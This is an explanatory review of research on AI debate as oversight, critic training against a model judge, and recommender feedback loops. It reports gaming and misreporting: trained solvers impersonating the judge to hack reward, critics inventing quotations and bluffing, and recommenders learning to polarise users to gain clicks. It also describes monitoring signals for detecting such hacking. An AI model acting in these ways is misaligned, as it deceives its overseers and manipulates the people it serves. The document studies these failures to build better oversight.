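The newest large test with people did not use the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The study collected 507 human decisions across all its formats.

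Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with consultancy it stayed about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but people were still wrong more than two times in five. The debate group had also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Pooling several people's choices after the debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

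Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models knew most of the answers before the debate began, so there were more right answers for a false argument to overturn than mistakes for a true one to correct. Carro and colleagues say the results give reason to doubt fully automated arrangements in which a weaker model judges stronger ones.

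People have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 participants judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. In some debates, one side also used padding, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

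The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. But they also didn't train the debaters to find whatever works best on people, as a developer who rewards wins would. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side.

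Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A gap like this would be alarming by Kovařík and Carey's check, but the stories in which the truthful side spoke second may just have been harder. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. Running the same debates in both orders would show whether speaking order caused the gap.

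Irving and colleagues had worried about a different bias, that people might not give up a false belief they already held. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found something similar when people checked a single model's answers. Their 106 participants answered questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They ended up right on 73% to 74% of the questions, while GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done as well by accepting all of its answers.

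These people chose their own searches, with no evidence hidden from them, and when they found nothing that directly contradicted the answer, they took this as confirmation. An overseer who looks for evidence herself also selects what she sees, and her selection is biased if she starts from the answer she is supposed to check. An opponent whose job is to contradict the answer might help, but the study barely tests this. In a pilot with an older model, people who saw a single argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates.

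### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the judge could see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) went beyond stories the judge couldn't read and added tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. This may mean that debate in the story experiments mostly supplied missing evidence and did little to improve the judge's reasoning.

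That objection matters much less here, though it is serious for anyone who wants debate to help people follow arguments beyond their understanding. Like the judges who hadn't read the story, the judge of the drug report sees only a small part of a long record, and advocates choose that part. The arrangement is meant to give the judge missing evidence, so the hidden-text experiments are more relevant.

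A consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Real systems usually defend the answer they consider best, and that answer is usually right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the model choose its side. When an opponent argued back, judges followed the model's choice less often, so they did slightly worse when it had chosen correctly but were less likely to endorse its mistakes. That is probably a good tradeoff for training, since endorsing a mistake teaches the policy to repeat it.

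*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes debate succeed or fail when the judge can see everything. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which is free to agree, says whether it is right. A weaker model then gives the verdict. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding the critic improved verdicts for three of the five pairs of models by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. Verdicts did not improve for the other two pairs.

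In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. With one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that included any checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to measure before deployment.

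The same conditions could explain some of the other results. Michael and colleagues' debaters had a large advantage over the judge because only they had read the story. Verified quotations gave the judge an easy way to check their claims. Carro and colleagues' model judges often knew the answer already and had no quotations to verify.

### Both sides need the whole pool

In nearly all of these experiments, both debaters could see everything relevant. A builder can easily lose this property without noticing. If the defender and the attacker of the drug report both work from the same five passages returned by one retriever, and the correction isn't among them, the attacker can't show the correction, however much it would gain by doing so. The two sides should have separate searches over the full pool, and the attacker should search for refutations.

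Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*).

Some alternatives rely less on the contest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to narrow their disagreement to points that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average accuracy improvement of 12.9%. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) keeps a single model but counts only the checks that its claim passes, each of which must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Picking the checks at random is one way to get that chance, and no selector can influence a random pick. But a judge who reads five of 200 passages at random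 will find a single correction only 2.5% of the time. Random checks suit common errors, while an opponent is more useful for an error that is rare and easy to search for.

A full debate may also be more than a builder needs. Elasky and colleagues found that judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals. One independent critique provided almost all the benefit at a lower cost. However, the critics in the study had not been trained to win verdicts, and a critic that works alone has no opponent to expose its selective use of evidence.

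## Limit a critic that is trained to win the judge's verdict

A developer can train a critic by rewarding it whenever the judge rejects the work it criticised. The critic then has a reason to search hard for real mistakes, and an equally good reason to learn anything else that gets work rejected. The most direct test of where this leads comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a solver and a critic against each other in front of a frozen judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The team overlaps with that of the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues.)

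### One model in two roles

The task was competition mathematics. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but only one of the main runs, which served as an upper bound, used them in the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both solver and critic, under different prompts. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it. Each could reason privately first, and the judge saw only the finished text.

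The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the solver for most of the training.

The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r, whether or not its criticism was true. With six of the eight votes, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

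In the DeepMind experiment, the judge also saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so the critic could add arguments but couldn't hide anything. The experiment doesn't cover a critic that chooses which passages the judge sees, as a critic of the drug report would. Choosing passages would give the critic more ways to help or mislead the judge.

### A measure of the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the known answers. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

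MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. Suppose a solver answers 100 problems and gets 70 right.

| State of the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.66 | 90% | 0.77 |
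| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.17 | 41% | 0.12 |

In the second row, the judge approves almost everything. Its accuracy still looks tolerable because most answers are right, but its MCC has fallen sharply. MCC falls whether the solver or the critic fools the judge, even though the solver's reward moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

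A frozen judge doesn't change, so if the questions come from the same set throughout, a fall in MCC must come from a change in what the solver or the critic writes. The researchers therefore treat a falling MCC as the signature of hacking. But MCC can also fall when the solver improves. If the judge keeps accepting 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones while the solver goes from 70% right to 95%, MCC drops from 0.77 to 0.50 merely because errors have become rare. A builder should therefore watch the two acceptance rates as well.

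### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. MCC fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

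With the critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the plateau probably matters more. A developer who lacks true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is hard to use. However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, to keep two-player training stable. Smaller updates could delay hacking on their own, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the critic's effect.

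The collapse without a critic also occurs in models other than DeepMind's. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on grade-school maths with its own verdicts as the reward, and had it answer with little reasoning so that it made many errors. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

### What word limits fix and what they cost

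The good result depended on capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. In preliminary runs without the cap, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The paper says that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

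The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can fit its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that survives any attack. If the critic wins regardless of what the solver writes, the solver's reward is close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, and the solver has nothing to learn from. With the cap, the outcome again depended on what the solver wrote. Runs with the three limits had similar training curves and peaks, so the exact limit within that range seems to matter little.

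A length cap doesn't make a critic honest, though. The trained critic often pointed to steps the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. At 150 words it turned to bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. One version of its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but the reward overrode the instruction, and by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

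The drawback of the cap is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic of the drug report might have to quote the original figure and the correction, then show that both refer to the same trial and group of patients. A builder could exempt verified quotations from the count, so that the limit restricts argument rather than evidence. Nobody has tested this, and a critic might learn to pad its case with quotations.

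How much the remaining tricks matter depends on what the verdict is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want a better solver, and after training they keep only its first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a determined defence lawyer and accept that it may lie as long as the solver improves. The tricks matter more to someone who uses the judge's verdict to decide whether to publish the drug report, because a critic that lies well can get a true report rejected.

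### A right of reply helps a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems and had to rely on what the players wrote. With this judge, adding a critic improved both MCC and accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the solver improved them further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as the stronger judge's with a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal showed no advantage.

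The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. The critic mostly bluffed when it faced the weak judge. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered in capitals and made accusations of its own. Made-up quotations are the easiest of these tricks to stop, because software can check for them, as it did in the story debates.

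### Reward the critic for faults that a check confirms

Another remedy is to reward the critic for finding real faults rather than for persuading the judge. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with a piece of work, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external validator checks that one point. If the fault is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the writer receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The length and emphasis of the critique don't affect the reward.

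On eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, this training reached a factual precision of 0.889 with 76,800 validator calls, compared with 0.867 and 438,949 calls for a method that checks every fact. For the drug report, the critic could be rewarded only when a check confirms that the correction it cites is in the pool and concerns the right trial. How well this works depends on the check. A search for an exact quotation is hard to fool, but a model that decides whether a correction matters is another judge, and the critic will learn to win that judge's verdict instead.

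A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict may still fail to change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a separate critic, first to classify solutions as right or wrong, and then to bring the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned the first task reasonably well but improved slowly on the second, which the researchers tentatively attributed to noisy votes or a judge whose verdicts were hard to change.

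The builder can also change what the judge does before it reads the arguments. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt told it to recompute the result and compare. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the solver's, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails on those same problems, and Zhou's judge failed on only about 7% of them. DeepMind's judge failed on a third of its problems, so committing first would protect it much less. Committing first also doesn't help if a biased retriever chose the judge's evidence.

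### Why other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of a concurrent experiment with a similar design. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious criticism, and hacking got worse as training went on. In a third experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs. Adding a critic generally improved the solver's accuracy, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference.

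| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard maths, with a quarter of answers still wrong at the peak | Easier maths that the starting model could largely solve | 28 coding, puzzle and proof questions that the solver usually failed |
| Judge | Smaller model that reasons before it votes | Weaker model | Mostly a one-word verdict without reasoning |
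| Critic's private reasoning | Any length | Short | None |
| Pressure on the critic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best of ten |

Starting skill may explain part of the disagreement. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that finds every real error can earn only five rejections honestly, and it can gain further reward only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this saturation led the other team to weaken its model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The restriction creates more errors to find, but it also gives the critic less reasoning to find them with. A critic that can't find the flaw still has to write something, and the easiest option is to bluff.

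Arcadia Alignment's transcripts fit this explanation, since more pressure on the critic helped when it could find the evidence and hurt when it couldn't. On one coding question, an ordinary critique gave no input that broke a wrong program, and the judge still put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave such an input, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no counterexample, and selecting them lowered the solver's accuracy.

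The finding that optimization added little is also uncertain, because the error bars were wide enough to hide a modest benefit. Best-of-N only picks among critiques the model would already write, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't discover a trick that works on every question. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit from extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques. Averaging is simpler than training a critic and doesn't reward the critic for bluffing.

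Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic sufficient on most questions, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than no critic. A plausible reason for the difference is that a solver under long training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas best-of-N selection gives it little opportunity to do so. *RLAC* also reports that critics that keep learning do better than fixed ones.

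In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an earlier study with more hopeful results, training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates but not in consultancies. The debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the hidden story as they had before training, while the consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated quotations from their first. Quoting helped because the judge couldn't read the story. The training was light by current standards, with two rounds on a model of 8 billion parameters. Small scale may explain a negative result in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), where models with a billion parameters, trained in the prover-estimator version of debate, settled into uninformative strategies.

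### Signs to watch during training

The simplest warning sign is a critic that wins more often than the work is wrong, a share that a builder can estimate from a sample with known answers. If 25% of solutions are wrong and the critic wins 60% of the time, at least 35 of every 100 solutions are right ones that the judge rejected. A steady win rate can hide a problem, because both players may be getting better at fooling the judge at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, which shows whether either one is still changing.

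Critique length is the second sign. The average should stay well below the cap, and a cluster of critiques just under it suggests that the critic would write more if allowed. Other useful measures are the amount of bold type and capitals, and how often the critic concedes when the work is right. If the concession rate falls towards zero, the critic is now attacking everything, and the judge can no longer use its objections to identify bad work.

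Neither sign can replace a direct test of the judge on cases with known answers that never enter the reward, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor. Reward on fresh questions is not a substitute, because hacking carries over to them easily. In the DeepMind runs, reward from the judge transferred to unseen problems better than reward from true answers did, presumably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question while mathematical skill varies between problems. A second judge is only a partial check. In the 2024 debate experiment, an untrained judge largely agreed with the training judge about which debaters were better (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about consultants (0.51), which exposed tricks specific to one judge. In Zhou's experiment, however, a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

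The test set needs plenty of wrong answers as well as right ones. If the judge's true rate of accepting wrong answers is 10%, it will usually accept one to eight out of 40, or 2.5% to 20%, so the true rate could double without anyone noticing. With 400 wrong answers, the usual range narrows to 7% to 13%.

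## Handle recommenders, whose choices shape the feedback they learn from

A recommender picks videos, posts or products for a user and learns what to show next from the user's reaction. The users are the overseers, and their clicks, likes and viewing times are the verdicts. The feed is the view, and the pool is everything the platform could have shown.

This loop can fail in two ways that need different remedies. First, people can't react to items the system never showed them, so the record has no feedback on those items. Second, what people see may change their tastes or opinions, and so change how they react later. A frozen model judge can't change, so a retriever trained on its verdicts can have only the first problem. Both problems can occur if the overseers are people, or a judge that learns from past verdicts.

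### How one unlucky showing can bury the better item

Suppose item A pleases 60% of users and item B pleases 70%. The system shows each item once and from then on always shows the one with the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, A succeeds and B fails. B's observed rate is then zero, and A's always stays above zero, so the system never shows B again.

The full risk is higher. Both items fail on their first showing 12% of the time. If the system then picks at random until a user likes one of them, A succeeds first in 46% of those cases, which adds 5.5 percentage points. The system can also bury B after both items have succeeded, so the chance of burying the better item is at least 23.5%.

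After 10,000 showings, A would have a logged success rate of about 60%, and B would have no successes from its one showing. The system would have missed about 1,000 users whom B would have pleased, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimate for A more precise.

Random exposure fixes this. If the system picks between A and B at random in 10% of showings, B gets about 500 of every 10,000 even while the system otherwise shows A. That is enough to measure B's rate to within about 2 points. Once the system has switched to B, the random showings of A result in about 50 fewer pleased users per 10,000 showings, compared with 1,000 fewer if it had stayed with A.

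### Weighting the reactions, and what it costs

Even with some random exposure, raw averages overstate an item's appeal if the system shows it mostly to people who like it. Suppose there are 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 other users, and B pleases 90% of the enthusiasts and 50% of the others. The system shows B to each enthusiast with probability 0.9 and to each other user with probability 0.1. It collects 810 pleased reactions from 900 enthusiasts and 50 from 100 other users. The raw average is 86%, although B would please only 70% of all 2,000 users.

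Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each reaction by the probability that the system would show the item to that user, called the propensity:

estimate = (1/n) Σ oᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of users, oᵢ is 1 if user i saw the item and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is 1 if she liked it and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the propensity. In the example, the estimate is (810/0.9 + 50/0.1) / 2,000 = 70%. The other users had a 0.1 chance of seeing B, so each one who saw it represents ten users, including nine who didn't. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) proposed this method for recommenders.

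The drawback is variance, because a single reaction carries more weight the more rarely the system shows an item. In each row below, the system shows B about 1,000 times in total, and the last column gives the standard error of the estimate.

| Chance that an enthusiast sees B | Chance that another user sees B | Weight of another user's reaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.1 points |
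| 90% | 10% | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 11.2 points |

In the last row, one more pleased user outside the enthusiasts would raise the estimate by 5 points.

Statisticians have several ways to reduce this noise. A self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. *StableDR* (2022) recounts the history of doubly robust methods, which first predict every user's reaction with a model and then use the weighted reactions only to correct the model's errors. Accurate predictions would reduce the standard error in the middle row from 3.5 points to about 2.5. Other methods rely on a small dataset that the platform collects by showing items uniformly at random.

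The propensities also have to be right. If the true probability of showing B to the other users is 0.1 but the platform uses 0.2, the estimate drops from 70% to 57.5%. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) finds that propensities estimated from logs are often miscalibrated and that calibrating them reduces the bias. A builder who controls the system can avoid the problem by randomising the system's choices and logging the probability of each.

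Weighting can't help if a passage's propensity is zero. Consider a retriever that learns from a judge's verdicts on reports like the one about the drug trial. Its builder could fill four of the five places as usual and the fifth with a random passage from the other 196, but each passage drawn this way would carry a weight of 196. Drawing only from the rest of the top 20 cuts the weight to 16, but then a correction that ranks fiftieth never reaches the judge, and no calculation can recover its effect. Even a perfectly weighted estimate measures only what the judge would approve, so if the judge tends to approve reports when the correction is missing, the estimate will reproduce that preference.

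### Retraining on its own results makes users more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens when a recommender keeps learning from reactions to its own recommendations. Each simulated community had 100 users whose preferences never changed, so any harm had to come from the data. The users already knew most of what they would get from an item, but they were more likely to pick items near the top of the list.

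The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that used everyone's true preferences. They measured the similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. For two users with 50 items each and 25 in common, the similarity is 25/75, or about 0.33.

When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained after every round, all four made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did, and the added similarity brought users no extra benefit. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. People with unusual tastes may therefore lose the most, which an average over all users would hide.

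The loop also distorts evaluation, because testing a new recommender on logged choices favours systems that resemble the one that produced the log. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting the data increased users' benefit and made their choices less alike, but they left a full study for later.

### When changing the users raises the score

Correcting for missing feedback assumes that users' preferences don't change. If they do, a recommender can raise its score either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender could cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

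Such a shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because drivers brake. But a learner may do better on its objective through a shift that its developers didn't want. A common precaution is to make the learner myopic, so that it optimizes only for the current step.

Krueger and colleagues show that this precaution can fail. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A myopic agent should always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents often began to cooperate, although each was still training only on its immediate reward. The copying favoured agents that cooperated,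 because cooperating in one round led to a higher score in the next.

The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. A developer who tries several retrievers every month and keeps the one with the best pass rate is running a similar outer loop, and could select for long-term influence that no single training run rewards.

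As a remedy, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They drew the problem as a causal influence diagram, the tool that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. The worrying path runs from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to if recommendations didn't affect people's interests.

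In one simulation, a system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. Showing this user only left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks if those chances stayed the same. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75%, showing her those ten and then 20 left-wing articles would get about 16 clicks, one from the first ten and 15 from the rest.

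The trained system learned this kind of strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out which side she was on, the second quarter showing her mostly right-wing content, and the second half showing her left-wing content. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of content. It didn't use the strategy on the centrist user because her views couldn't be shifted.

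The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that a standard algorithm will find such an effect if it exists. A simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whatever had worked best, earned similar rewards. The training still settled on the manipulative strategy every time they repeated it, so an algorithm can learn to manipulate users even when manipulation has no large advantage over a simple rule.

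Known fixes for reward tampering don't carry over easily to recommenders. Several require that the user's hidden interests leave no trace in what the system observes, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which reflect those interests. Another option is to reward the system using a fixed model of the user's original interests. That removes the incentive to change her interests, but if she developed a genuine interest in politics, the system would serve her as if she hadn't.

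### Estimating the change before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change people. The developer trains a model on past logs to predict how users' choices develop, then runs the new recommender on users simulated with that model.

Someone also has to decide which changes in preferences are acceptable. The paper suggests comparing users' current preferences with their initial ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. It scores the items they chose by each of the three sets. If a recommender has led people to like something they otherwise wouldn't, the items will score well by their current preferences and poorly by the other two. Adding all three scores to the training objective penalises the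 recommender for such changes.

These are the results when the researchers used the true behaviour of their simulated users. Higher is better.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

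A platform that measured only engagement, the first column, would choose the second recommender. Its users' preferences changed so that they enjoyed what it showed them, but by their original preferences those recommendations were worth nothing. The myopic recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The paper describes the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but it is about 30%, which a commercial platform would probably not accept unless required to.

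In practice, the developer would have only the learned model of the users. When the researchers both trained and scored the unpenalised recommender with that model, its estimated total was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm from the worse one. Carroll and colleagues also designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated. Random recommendations are a questionable stand-in for natural development, since real users don't have random feeds.

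All four studies are simulations. They show what learning algorithms do when they can increase their reward by changing users. The evidence on how much feeds change real people comes from the field experiments below.

### Experiments that turned the algorithm down

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran the largest experiments on the two platforms around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook ranked content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for the treatment group. Such content made up 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

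The treated users saw less content with uncivil language and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But the treatment had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. This is strong evidence that a few months of a more balanced feed does not make people noticeably less polarised.

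Three details make the result less surprising. The content that replaced posts from like-minded sources came mostly from sources with no clear leaning, and exposure to the other side rose only modestly. Users were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political.

A second experiment replaced the ranked feeds on both platforms with feeds that showed the newest posts first. According to a summary from George Washington University, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), people then spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes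 us overblown* notes that a third experiment, which reduced reshared posts, also left political attitudes unchanged.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter by examining posts and people's immediate reactions to them. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

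The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the comparison feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, users felt worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. Users' decisions to follow angry accounts can't explain the difference, because the comparison feed came from accounts the same users had chosen.

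For anyone who treats clicks as evidence of what users want, the users' own opinions of the tweets matter most. According to the published version of the audit, users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 standard deviations), and wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. A system that learns from engagement can therefore increase engagement while choosing political posts that its users would rather not see.

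Ranking posts by what people say they want can filter out opposing views. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to sort, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of them, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

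The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and feeling worse about the other party right after reading an angry post may not last. That may be enough to reconcile the audit with the null results from Facebook.

### An experiment that changed one kind of content

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested for effects that last at least a few days. A browser extension reordered users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they scrolled. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved posts that showed at least four. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with treatment during the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

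Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States, which makes it sound larger than two points out of 100. The effects were also oddly similar in size, given that one treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts and the other added only 23%.

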